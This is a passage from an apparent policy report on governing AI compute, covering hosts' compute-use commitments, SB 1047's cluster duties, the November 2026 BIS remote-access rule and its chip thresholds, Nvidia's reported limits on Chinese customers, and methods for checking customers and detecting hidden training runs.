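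Banking history suggests that imposing penalties matters more than writing them into the rules. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports increased sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, a small sum for a large bank. This is only one episode, and customers also became more evasive, but it supports Egan and Heim's advice to impose real penalties early.

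A forfeitable bond avoids the need to sue a host abroad. The host deposits money with a bank, which pays it out if the examiner finds that the host ignored a violation. Unless the agreement allows it, the recipient cannot quietly forgive the host in exchange for a favour. However, bonds tie up capital that smaller hosts may not have. The size of a private bond must also bear some relation to the recipient's loss, because American courts generally refuse to enforce contract terms they see as punishment.

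The agreement should last as long as the chips remain useful. If it binds only the host that signed it, anyone who buys the data centre takes the chips free of any promise. The host should therefore have to get the buyer to sign the agreement before a sale. Lenders should have to accept similar terms, since they may seize the chips if the host cannot repay its debts.

### California's version

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, which would have put several of these terms into law, but the governor vetoed it that September (CalMatters, *SB 1047*, 2024). Most of the bill concerned developers, but one section set duties for anyone operating a "computing cluster". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined this as a set of machines that could train AI, were linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum of at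 least 10^20 operations per second.

The duties would have applied when a customer used enough compute to train a "covered model", which for a model trained from scratch meant more than 10^26 operations costing over $100 million. The operator would have had to obtain the customer's identity, contact details, business purpose and source of payment, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It would have had to repeat these checks before each further use on that scale. It would also have had to log the IP address, date and time of each access, and keep records of its compliance for seven years for the state's Attorney General.

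The bill also required operators to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of "any resources being used to train or operate ...". A California Assembly committee, analysing an earlier version, had described a power to shut down resources used for training. Covering resources used to operate models extends the shutdown to services that the public may be using.

The section is a good model for an agreement's record-keeping terms but a weak one for almost everything that comes after them. It required operators to be able to shut a customer down "promptly", but it set no deadline and named no event that would oblige them to do it. The bill also did not specify how quickly the customer's compute had to be able to train a covered model. At 40% of peak speed, the smallest cluster under the definition would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days, but a customer renting a tenth of it would need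 most of a year. An operator could have argued either way about whether that customer's share was "sufficient".

Even the size of that smallest cluster was uncertain, because the bill did not specify the bit length of the numbers in the calculation. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the minimum was roughly 101,000 H100s for 16-bit operations and half that for 8-bit. TPP avoids this problem because it accounts for bit length.

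The bill set small fines for operators, capped at $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for a later one and $10 million for a group of related violations, although the Attorney General could also seek damages and court orders. The first fine could have been 0.05% of what the customer was paying for its compute. By contrast, a developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could owe 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for a later one. A similar percentage for operators would have given them a much better reason to act.

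A year after the veto, the governor signed SB 53, another AI bill by the same senator. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor of California, 2025) describes it as a transparency law for frontier AI development.

### When the host cuts off the wrong customer

A host can suspend an innocent customer because two companies share an address, because a reseller supplied bad data, or because a permitted job looked like a forbidden one. Even a correct suspension can hurt people who did nothing wrong, such as hospitals that use the customer's model to transcribe notes or an emergency service that uses it to route calls. Heim and colleagues mention large model deployments whose failure could take down dozens of critical services nationwide.

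SB 1047 would have required a developer shutting down its model to consider disruption to critical infrastructure. It placed no such duty on cluster operators, although an operator would usually know less than the developer about who depended on the model.

An agreement can protect bystanders by letting customers register critical services in advance. The host keeps the chips behind those services running for a fixed period while users find a replacement. A violator could abuse this by registering its entire cluster as a hospital service, so the agreement should cap the protected chips at the number the service has been using.

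The host also risks a lawsuit. A refund for ten days of lost compute may be modest, but a customer might also claim damages for a missed product launch or a lost contract. This risk discourages hosts from acting even on good evidence. If a host thinks there is a 30% chance that its suspicion is wrong, and a wrongful cut-off would cost it $50 million in damages, its expected damages are $15 million. The penalty for inaction has to exceed that amount plus the revenue the host expects to lose by acting.

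A safe-harbour clause removes that extra cost by protecting a host that acts in good faith. American law already gives banks similar protection when they report suspicious transactions. The nearest proposal for cloud hosts is Egan and Heim's suggestion that a statute could shield them from antitrust claims when they share information to catch evasive customers. That would cover sharing the information but not suspending a customer afterwards.

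A host that wrongly cuts off a customer should be immune from liability only if it followed the agreed steps, recorded its evidence and restored service by the deadline. Blanket immunity would give hosts little reason to avoid mistakes. Even when the host is immune, the customer should get its money back, perhaps with a fixed payment on top. A host that carried out every check and still missed a violation should keep its bond, because otherwise hosts will cut off anyone who looks suspicious.

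A contract can give the cloud provider only some of this protection. A customer can agree to limit its claims when it signs its cloud contract, but a hospital that relies on that customer has no contract with the provider. Protecting the provider from the hospital's claims would require legislation.

### What governments can offer in return

Access to scarce AI chips is probably the strongest incentive for a host to accept these terms. Governments can also offer electricity, land, purchases and legal protection.

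Electricity is valuable because data centres now wait in long queues for it. IFP reports that in February 2026 the US utility Dominion had about 70 gigawatts of requests from large users, nearly three times the highest demand it had ever served. In its "speed for security" proposal, IFP asks the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate transmission, to let some data centres connect sooner. To qualify, a data centre would have to be able to cut its consumption when the grid is short of power and accept binding security measures. These include separate networks for office systems, AI jobs and power controls, and prompt disclosure of cyberattacks that could affect its consumption. An outsider would have to attest to the measures before the power came on and periodically afterwards. Data centres that waited in the ordinary queue would not have to meet these conditions.

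IFP wants to stop attackers from using a data centre's power demand against the grid. Its conditions do not cover who rents the chips or what they train, and an energy regulator might struggle to justify adding them. The structure would still suit a compute-use commitment, since the host chooses to accept the duties in exchange for something it badly wants. But the government has much less leverage once the site has power. Disconnecting the site would harm every tenant, so withholding priority for the host's next expansion would be a more credible sanction.

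Governments can set broader conditions when they lease land for data centres. Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Biden signed on 14 January 2025, directed the Defense and Energy Departments to lease federal sites for frontier AI data centres. The leases would require compliance with security standards for facilities and model weights. Data centre owners or operators would sign a memorandum with the Commerce Department on evaluating the models at the site for national-security risks. They would also report who was investing in the infrastructure and in the models running there, and would limit the involvement of anyone the departments objected to on national-security grounds. That last condition is close to a compute-use rule, although the order left the departments to judge when it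 applied.

President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025. His replacement, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), offers large data centre projects federal land, faster permits, and possibly loans, grants and tax incentives. It omits the earlier requirements on model evaluation and investor reporting, so a host now has little reason to accept such duties in exchange for federal land it might get without them. The reversal also shows that inducements based on an executive order are weak, because the next president can withdraw the order.

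Procurement gives a government more lasting influence, because the government can refuse to renew a contract with a host that breaks its commitment. This works only on hosts that want government business. A safe harbour costs the treasury little and may be the cheapest inducement. The host benefits from it only when it follows the agreed procedure.

### A worked agreement

Halden Compute, a hypothetical host, has 50,000 H100s at one site. Their combined TPP is about 790 million, or 66 times the limit in the November 2026 rule. One reseller, Orrin Cloud, rents 6,000 of the chips and sublets them to smaller tenants. Halden made its commitment to the host state's ministry of technology in return for land and an early grid connection. The agreement uses the US limit as a contract term, and any duties under US law apply separately.

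| Part | What the agreement provides |
|---|---|
| Customers covered | Anyone who, together with related companies, has more than 6 million TPP (about 380 H100s), including Orrin's tenants |
| Forbidden use | More than 12 million TPP to or for a group with its parent headquarters in a listed country, unless it has a licence |
| Checks | Owners, controllers, source of funds and intended beneficiary, every year and after any change of ownership |
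| Records | Chip-hours, logins, payments, refusals and dismissed alerts, for seven years |
| Trigger | Halden opens an inquiry on listed warning signs; an independent examiner decides whether a violation occurred |
| Response | Freeze on new capacity and file transfers by day 1; notice to the ministry and tenants by day 2; answers by day 5; capacity cut below the limit on day 6; decision by day 16 |
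| Appeal | To a second examiner within ten days, with the suspension in force |
| Bystanders | Registered critical services keep their usual chips for up to 30 days after a cut-off |
| Reseller | Orrin's tenants accept the same terms, and Halden can suspend any of them directly |
| Audit | Two random inspections a year, including dismissed alerts |
| Penalty | A $60 million bond, payable on the examiner's finding that Halden ignored a violation |
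| Duration | Five years, binding any buyer of the chips |

One of Orrin's tenants rents 500 chips (7.9 million TPP) and another rents 400 (6.3 million TPP). Each is below the 12 million limit but above the 6 million at which checks begin. In a routine comparison, Halden finds that both tenants pay from the same bank account and administer their chips from the same few internet addresses. If one group controls both tenants, it has 14.2 million TPP, which is over the limit.

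Shared payments and addresses are on the list of warning signs, so Halden opens an inquiry. By day 1 it has frozen the tenants' file transfers and barred them from renting more chips. On day 2 it informs the ministry and sends questions through Orrin. The first tenant supplies a share register that leads to a holding company. The second refuses to name its main investor, which is another warning sign under the agreement.

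Orrin objects and threatens to take its business elsewhere. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, Halden would lose about $26 million if Orrin's 6,000 chips sat idle for three months. If audits have a 50% chance of exposing a violation that Halden ignored, Halden would expect to lose $30 million of its $60 million bond by doing nothing, so it is slightly better off continuing with enforcement. The bond would be far too small if the suspect were a tenant with 30,000 chips.

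On day 6, Halden cuts the two tenants to a combined 700 chips, or about 11.1 million TPP. Even if one listed group turns out to control both tenants, it now has less than the limit. Halden does not cut the 60 chips that the second tenant uses to run a registered transcription service for two hospitals.

The examiner compares the share register, payment records and login data, and on day 16 finds that both tenants belong to one group, which has its headquarters in a listed country and has no licence. Halden suspends both tenants, except for the 60 hospital chips, which run for another 30 days while the hospitals find a new supplier. The files stay frozen until the appeal period ends.

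If the examiner had found no common owner, Halden would have restored the missing 200 chips and refunded ten days' rent, about $96,000. Suspending all 900 chips on day 6 would have raised the refund to $432,000 and shut down the hospitals' service over a false suspicion.

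## Commitments required as a condition of buying AI chips

Offers of land and grid connections influence only the hosts that want them. Nearly every host wants advanced AI chips, and US export law covers most of those worth buying. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can therefore require suppliers to obtain information and commitments from a data centre company before shipping chips to it. This is probably the strongest means any government now uses to influence hosts outside its territory.

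US control extends to chips made abroad. Under the "foreign direct product" rule, a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes with US technology can need a US licence even if it never enters the United States. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope when it repealed other controls in November 2026, so advanced chips built into foreign products stay under its jurisdiction. A host that wants to avoid US control has to find chips made without US technology.

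### Three earlier schemes

BIS created the Data Center Validated End User programme in *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) so that suppliers would not need a separate licence for each shipment. In exchange, the host had to meet strict requirements at the start, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*.

BIS's review of applicants could be intrusive. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), an applicant might have to give BIS detailed information about its customers, security measures and compliance procedures. The government of the country where the data centre was located also had to assure the United States that the technology would be safe there. A host that broke its promises to BIS risked losing an easy supply of chips, which gave it a reason to keep them. But BIS presented the programme as a way to improve physical security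 and cybersecurity and to reduce exporters' paperwork, and limiting who could rent the chips was a smaller part of it.

In January 2025 BIS went much further with the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere in the world and controlled the weights, or learned parameters, of some advanced models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the rule's exceptions let companies and countries get large clusters if they accepted safety and security measures. Without a licence, a customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, which the White House equated to roughly 1,700 advanced chips. For larger amounts, BIS expanded the validated end-user programme so that a trusted cloud company could qualify for many countries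 at once.

No host ever had to keep these promises. Most of the duties were due to start in May 2025, and that month BIS announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule. Holland & Knight (2026) report that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found a year later that the announcement was itself a "rule", which BIS should have submitted to Congress before it could formally take effect. The worldwide licence requirement remained in the regulations for 18 months while BIS declined to apply it. Any host that had spent money preparing to qualify got nothing in return and has good reason to be wary of the next scheme.

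The January 2026 policy on chips for China requires commitments from the Chinese recipient. It covers chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X only when they are shipped directly from the United States. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* notes that BIS still presumes it will refuse licences to re-export the same chips from another country or to transfer them within one. The exporter must certify that the United States has enough of the chips and have them tested there by a third party. An exporter may send China at most half the volume it sells to US customers.

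The recipient does most of the screening. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), a Chinese data centre that rents out the chips must vet its customers and keep out anyone on a US prohibited list or with ties to a foreign military. The exporter must confirm that no banned user will get access, even remotely or after the sale, and in some cases must name the intended remote users. An exporter can get a Chinese data centre to promise this screening but will struggle to check whether it keeps the promise. The main sanction for breaking it is that BIS can refuse the next licence.

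### How the November 2026 rule works

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, the interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, concerns data centres outside the United States that serve Chinese companies. Its central provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that two things are true:

1. The chips, servers or related technology are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP of computing power.
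2. That computing power goes to or for companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

The first condition counts only the compute that these companies can use. A host with 50,000 H100s can rent 49,500 of them to European customers and 500 to a Chinese one without reaching the limit. But once the compute available to these companies exceeds the limit, a supplier needs a licence to send any covered chips to that data centre, including chips meant for the European customers, so one Chinese tenant can delay the host's whole expansion. National Law Review adds that no licence exceptions apply and that BIS decides each application case by case.

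BIS can regulate chips that are already installed because it defines "transfer" broadly. Export law covers transfers of goods within a foreign country, and BIS counts a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as a transfer. If a host in Thailand rents 1,000 H100s to a Japanese company and then rents the same chips to a Chinese one, BIS considers this a transfer for which the host needs a licence, even though the chips stay in the same racks and the host still owns them. National Law Review notes that BIS can also require a licence by telling a particular company that a shipment carries an unacceptable risk.

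Companies cannot avoid the restriction by buying foreign-made servers. Under the de minimis rule, US export law often disregards a small share of American content in a foreign product. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that companies cannot use this allowance for advanced US chips if they have reason to know that the finished product will serve the restricted use.

Suppliers now also need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports, and a separate arrangement covers the United Arab Emirates. BIS can attach conditions to every purchase by other hosts in the five countries, much as it could have under the abandoned worldwide scheme. The exemption gives American cloud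 companies an advantage over local ones.

### What 12 million TPP buys

The threshold in chips depends on the model. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96.

A host can therefore provide up to 757 H100s without exceeding the limit. The National Law Review made the same calculation for other hardware.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
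| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This is a small amount of compute by frontier AI standards, less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive each year without a licence. BIS guidance from May 2025 had directed exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts. 758 H100s draw about 1 megawatt, assuming each needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server, network and cooling. A host can therefore now reach the limit with a single tenant that uses a small part of one building.

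The low threshold makes it harder to evade the rule by splitting compute across hosts, since a company that wants 20,000 H100s would need at least 27 hosts to stay under it. It also covers Chinese companies that have nothing to do with frontier AI or the military. Those companies may find it simpler to rent 700 chips than to wait for a licence.

### Linked sites and several tenants

The rule adds up a tenant's capacity across "linked data centers", so a host cannot avoid the limit by dividing the tenant's chips between them. Data centers are linked if their physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. If a Chinese company rents 500 H100s in Malaysia and 300 in Indonesia from a host that runs both sites as one pool, the total is 12.7 million TPP.

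Cloud companies connect most of their sites in some way, so the definition leaves room for argument. Two data centres that only back up each other's files replicate data but do not balance workloads, so a host could reasonably claim that they are not linked. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advise companies to document the method they use, which at least gives a host something to show BIS if they later disagree.

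The firm also finds it unclear whether a host must add up the compute it provides to separate Chinese customers. Two unrelated companies with 400 H100s each are both well below the 12 million TPP cap, but together they have 12.7 million. The rule refers to access for "companies", and the plural suggests a combined total. If a host could count each customer separately, it could serve any number of them with up to 757 H100s each, and the cap would do little to limit the total compute that China rents. Until BIS clarifies this, it is safer for a host to count all of these customers together.

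The rule contains no obvious way to add up what one customer rents from several unconnected hosts. A Chinese group could rent 700 H100s from each of three hosts, for a total of 2,100. The group would struggle to use them all for a single training run, because chips training a model together exchange data constantly and need fast connections. It could much more easily use them to serve finished models to the public.

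### Owners, intermediaries and silence

BIS expects a supplier to find out how the host checks its customers and to be able to show officials what it learned. The checks must cover whether persons in the listed countries own or control any of the host's customers, directly or indirectly. If the host refuses to answer, or cannot, BIS presumes that the supplier knows the chips are going to a restricted use. The supplier then has to resolve the doubt or get a licence before it ships.

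Under this presumption, a host that says nothing about its customers faces the same obstacle as one that admits to serving Chinese companies above the limit. Under an ordinary duty not to sell for a forbidden purpose, the host would gain by saying little, because the supplier could honestly claim ignorance. Hosts that have promised their customers confidentiality will have to renegotiate or look for a way to answer without naming them.

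Lawyers disagree about how far the ownership test goes. The licence requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Jones Day describe the covered customers more broadly, as companies that are in China or that Chinese persons own or control. Holland & Knight think the rule's note on customer checks extends the meaning of "parent" to include control as well as ownership. For example, a start-up in Singapore might have a Chinese founder who holds 30% of the shares but most of the votes. It would have no Chinese parent company in the usual sense, but a careful supplier would treat it as covered. BIS says it included the ownership checks to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs, which supports the cautious reading.

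The words "to or for" also cover customers with no Chinese owners. BIS counts compute that a host provides to, say, an Australian company if that company trains AI models for a Chinese client, takes part in training them, or supplies finished models to the client. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects hosts to need information about their customers' own customers, which may mean rewriting contracts at both levels. It is unclear whether all of the Australian company's compute then counts towards the limit or only the part that serves the Chinese client, and the difference might be thousands of chips.

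None of these duties is an advance commitment by the host. The host tells its supplier who its customers are today, but that doesn't oblige it to turn away a Chinese tenant next year. A supplier that wants protection will need a contract in which the host promises to stay below the limit, report changes of ownership, and suspend any tenant that puts it over the limit. Suppliers have a strong reason to demand such a contract because the rule doesn't let them rely on a host's silence.

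### Notices and the February deadline

When suppliers give the required notice about later changes of use, they must also state who needs the licence. According to Jones Day, that is the company that uses or transfers the chips for the restricted purpose. A host that has received this notice will find it very hard to claim later that it did not know the rule.

The rule makes no permanent exception for existing customers. Hosts already providing a "significant volume" of compute to covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that filing an application by then is not enough, so hosts depend on how quickly BIS processes applications. The rule is open for comment until 19 January 2027, but this does not delay its requirements. Only shipments already in transit got separate relief, with 30 days to arrive.

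BIS did not define "significant volume". A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to expect that it means more than 12 million TPP, in line with the main threshold, and Jones Day treats "significant volume" and that threshold as the same. A host with a 600-chip Chinese tenant is probably safe, but it can rely only on the law firms' inference.

The stated consequence of missing the deadline is "future export restrictions". A host that keeps serving an existing tenant has arguably made no new transfer, so BIS threatens the host's next chip purchase instead. How much the threat matters depends on the host's plans. For example, a host renting 2,000 H100s to a Chinese company at $2 an hour would take in about $35 million a year. If it plans to buy 10,000 more chips and expects a profit of 50 cents per chip-hour on them, losing that purchase would cost it about $44 million a year, and it should drop the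 tenant. If it plans to buy only 5,000, it would lose about $22 million a year and might prefer to keep the tenant. A host that already has all the chips it needs can ignore the threat until those chips become obsolete.

### The exemption for recommender systems

A host may exceed 12 million TPP if the excess compute serves only "commercial recommender systems". The definition excludes generative models and requires that a system be designed, and used by customers, exclusively to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. The supplier must also submit information about the arrangement to BIS online.

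The exemption makes commercial sense because large Chinese shopping and video companies serve customers worldwide and need local computing to do it. It is also an obvious loophole, because the customer alone decides how to use the chips and can have them rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. The host has a duty to report accurately, but it can do so only if it can tell these jobs apart.

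### Whether BIS has the authority

The main reason to doubt BIS's authority over rentals is its earlier view that selling computing capacity is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act would remove that doubt by giving BIS express power over rentals. Li (2026), in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, reported that the House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. The Senate had not approved it by late November. If the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse.

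BIS issued the November rule, but according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council drafted it. The rule does not rely on the bill. Its licence requirement applies to a shipment or transfer of chips, and the rental matters only as the chips' intended use. Export law has regulated the end use of goods for decades. According to The Vanguard USA, BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls".

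That argument is strong for new shipments. If BIS may forbid the sale of a chip that will help design a missile, it can plausibly forbid the sale of one that a Chinese company will use remotely. The argument is weaker for chips already in a data centre, because the chip stays where it is and the customer gets only remote access. A court would have to accept that renting a chip to a new customer "transfers" it. Opponents can also ask why Congress was considering a new power if BIS already had it. BIS can answer that the bill would cover access to cloud services in general, whereas its rule concerns particular chips that left the United States or contain US technology. Courts seldom give much weight to bills that Congress has not passed, so the dispute over the bill may not decide the matter.

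A host in one of the five newly restricted countries would gain little from winning such a case. It might establish that it needs no licence to rent its existing chips to a Chinese company, but its supplier would still need a licence to ship it more chips, and BIS could consider the rental when deciding whether to grant one. A host in Germany or Japan would be in a better position to litigate, because the destination alone doesn't trigger a licence requirement there.

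### The older rule and the 50 percent test

BIS bases its claim that its 2023 rule already covered some of these rentals on the words "for an entity". It considers chips to be "for" a Chinese company if the company bought them through others, or if it was the exclusive or primary remote user of the data centre, where "primary" means using more than 50% of the total compute. In BIS's view, anyone who read the rule more narrowly and broke it should report themselves.

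People who read the rule when it appeared seem to have understood it differently. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) described its purpose as stopping Chinese firms from getting chips through foreign subsidiaries and branches. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), BIS stated in guidance of May 2026 that exports to any company with a Chinese parent still needed a licence, even if the recipient was in Singapore or Malaysia. This guidance concerns companies that receive chips, and companies that rent them do not receive any.

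The wording gives BIS some support. "For an entity" is broader than "to an entity", and the difference must mean something. In ordinary English, a data centre built to serve one Chinese tenant is for that tenant. BIS's position is weaker on the 50% figure, which does not appear in the words of the 2023 requirement that the law firms quote. A company could hardly have complied with a numerical test that BIS had not yet announced, and a judge asked to impose a penalty for conduct in 2024 would probably take that into account.

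The older 50% test uses a tenant's share of a data centre, while the new November threshold is an absolute amount. For a single Chinese tenant renting H100s, they work out as follows.

| Chips in the data centre | Chips the tenant rents | Share | Aggregate TPP | Licence needed under BIS's reading of the 2023 rule | Licence needed under the November 2026 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 6.3 million | No | No |
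| 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 9.5 million | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 31.7 million | No | Yes |
| 1,500 | 900 | 60% | 14.2 million | Yes | Yes |

A small host can therefore break the older rule while staying below the new threshold, so checking only the 12 million figure is not enough. BIS's wording also refers to "an entity" as the primary user, so three unrelated Chinese tenants with 20% each would take up 60% of a data centre without any of them being its primary user.

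### Data centres inside the United States

A Chinese company that wants 5,000 H100s can still rent them in Virginia without triggering the November rule. According to National Law Review, this is because the rule covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and chips that an American host installs at home have not left the United States. The 2024 draft on cloud providers would have required the host to identify such a customer, but it never took effect.

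The rule applies to a data centre in Johor but not to one in Virginia, even though US officials can far more easily inspect the one in Virginia, subpoena its records and fine its owner. The rule may also draw some Chinese customers to American clouds. Egan and Heim would see an advantage in that, since the United States would keep the revenue and could end the access at any time. But somebody would still have to notice what the customer was doing, and no equivalent federal rule requires the host to check. The Remote Access Security Act might fill the gap if Congress passes it.

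### Nvidia's reported demand

Nvidia seems to have imposed its own condition before BIS did. On 3 November 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had told cloud providers to get at least 51% of their business from customers outside China. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026) reports that the newspaper relied on five people familiar with the matter and that Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the story to the news agency AFP. Sales staff and regional managers passed on the requirement by word of mouth, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*. The requirement dated from the summer and applied worldwide, but only to future contracts.

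CNBC later reported, according to Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*, that Nvidia had said it would not sell to customers that rented more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. Since two news organisations have described much the same demand, it is probably real. However, no written version has come to light, and the accounts differ on what a host has to count. TechRadar mentions revenue in one place and services in another, while CNBC mentions chips.

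Whether a host meets Nvidia's demand can depend on whether the test counts revenue or chips. Suppose a host with 1,000 chips rents 600 to Chinese companies at $1.50 an hour each and 400 to others at $3. Chinese customers use 60% of its compute but supply only 43% of its revenue, so the host passes only the revenue test. BIS's 50% test under the older rule counts compute, so a single Chinese company renting all 600 chips would be the primary user.

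No published account establishes that Nvidia knew how officials were reading the 2023 rule, though the similarity between its figure and BIS's suggests it might have. The two tests also differ, because Nvidia's demand reportedly combines all of a host's Chinese customers, whereas BIS's wording concerns a single dominant user.

For a large host, the November rule is far stricter than Nvidia's condition. A host with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies and still satisfy Nvidia. Those 4,900 chips total 77.6 million TPP, more than six times what BIS allows without a licence.

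Nvidia's demand is also a poor commitment. Hosts have no text that defines a Chinese customer and no deadline for complying, and Nvidia can relax the condition for a buyer it wants to keep. Nvidia has an interest in doing so, and it responded to the reports by stressing that US policy encourages cloud companies to win business everywhere. The demand's strength is that a host cannot expand without chips, and TechRadar reports that Nvidia has cut the number of Asian companies authorised to buy its AI chips by more than half this year.

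### Early signs of compliance

The clearest evidence so far is a CNBC report of 26 November 2026, relayed by Singh, that companies selling Nvidia chips had told "neoclouds", the newer firms that specialise in renting out AI chips, to exclude Chinese customers if they wanted to keep buying. This demand is much stricter than the rule, which permits up to 12 million TPP without a licence. Some sellers also appeared to be looking for other buyers for chips intended for data centres with Chinese tenants.

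Sellers have good reasons to demand more than the law requires. If a seller permits a little Chinese business, it has to find out how many chips each tenant uses, whether the host's sites are linked and who is behind the tenants. Banning all Chinese business leaves the seller with less to check, although it still has to identify disguised customers. The seller also loses little as long as other buyers are waiting. A ban hurts hosts and Chinese customers whose rentals are lawful. A Singapore cloud provider told reporters that even Nvidia's milder condition made it hard to find enough customers outside China and America.

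These reports describe what sellers asked for, and they rely largely on unnamed sources. Hosts may have agreed and then done nothing, or moved Chinese tenants behind intermediaries. TechRadar's prices suggest how much such evasion could be worth. A rack of B300s that cost about $600,000 internationally reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China in October 2026. By the start of December, no public record showed a host closing a Chinese customer's account because of the rule, BIS granting a licence under it, or a company reporting its own past rentals. Better evidence should come after 17 February 2027, when hosts that kept their large Chinese tenants will either hold licences or be waiting to see whether BIS blocks their next order.

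## What hosts can detect and what escapes them

To keep its Chinese customers below 12 million TPP, a host has to know which customers are Chinese and how many chips each one rents. A rule about training also requires the host to know what the chips are doing and how many operations they have performed. Hosts know less about who is behind an account than about how many chips it uses. Researchers did not begin systematically testing whether anyone can recognise training that a customer is trying to hide until mid-2026.

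### Who the customer is

A thorough identity check requires much more than the contact and payment details hosts already hold. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a check for chip buyers that a host could also apply to its tenants. The checker collects much the same details as Egan and Heim's scheme does, including the company's ownership structure, and compares the names with US government lists of sanctioned and restricted parties. Doing this by hand is slow, so they recommend commercial software that searches company filings for links to listed parties.

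A company can pass all these comparisons and still fall under the November 2026 rule, because the rule covers any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, including companies that are not on any list. Ownership therefore matters most, and a customer can disguise it. A nominee in Singapore who holds shares for someone else under a private agreement looks like a real owner in the company register. The software finds only the links that its database contains. It can also flag the wrong company, for instance when a director shares a common name with a sanctioned person.

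Avellar and Grunewald rate these enhanced checks "medium", meaning that they provide real assurance but a sophisticated evader could still get round them. They based the rating on judgement rather than testing. They see the checks as a way to screen buyers before a sale, not to monitor them afterwards. A host is better placed than a chip seller to monitor its customers, because it deals with them every month and can notice when a different company starts paying the bills.

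An easier check is to compare the customer's declared use with its known business. A small biology laboratory that rents thousands of chips should prompt questions. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check "low" because an evader with moderate resources can set up or buy a company whose business would explain the demand.

### Telling training from other work

Hosts need to recognise training when a rule restricts it or when a customer has promised to do something else. The way training works leaves physical traces. In each step, the chips run the model on a batch of data (the forward pass), calculate how each parameter contributed to the errors (the backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations), and adjust the parameters (the optimiser update). Inference, in which a finished model answers questions, needs only the forward pass. In a large cluster, the chips also exchange results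 after each training step, so the site's power draw rises and falls about once a second.

Early classifiers learned these patterns from customers who were not trying to evade detection. In April 2026, Ansari cited one group that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but noted that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion. Four studies have since done so, one of them in simulation.

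Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to detect training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic, sampled once a second. They made 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop processor to the B200. Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of training runs and mistook 3.1% of other work for training.

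They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and improving the classifier, testing it each time on an unseen family of disguises. The classifier averaged 92.2% across 20 families, including some designed by evaders who had studied it. It caught only 43% in the hardest case, a disguise that mixed inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Because LoRA adapts an existing model, it is poorly suited to training a frontier model from scratch, the activity most compute thresholds target.

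When few customers break the rules, even a small error rate can make most alarms false. Suppose a host watches 1,000 jobs whose owners say they are not training, and ten of the owners are lying. At its error rates for undisguised work, the classifier would catch nearly all ten but also flag about 30 honest customers, so three out of four alarms would be false. The host can require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but it will then miss more training. Rahman and Tajdari expect regulators and providers to prefer different thresholds, which is a good reason for a commitment to fix the threshold in advance.

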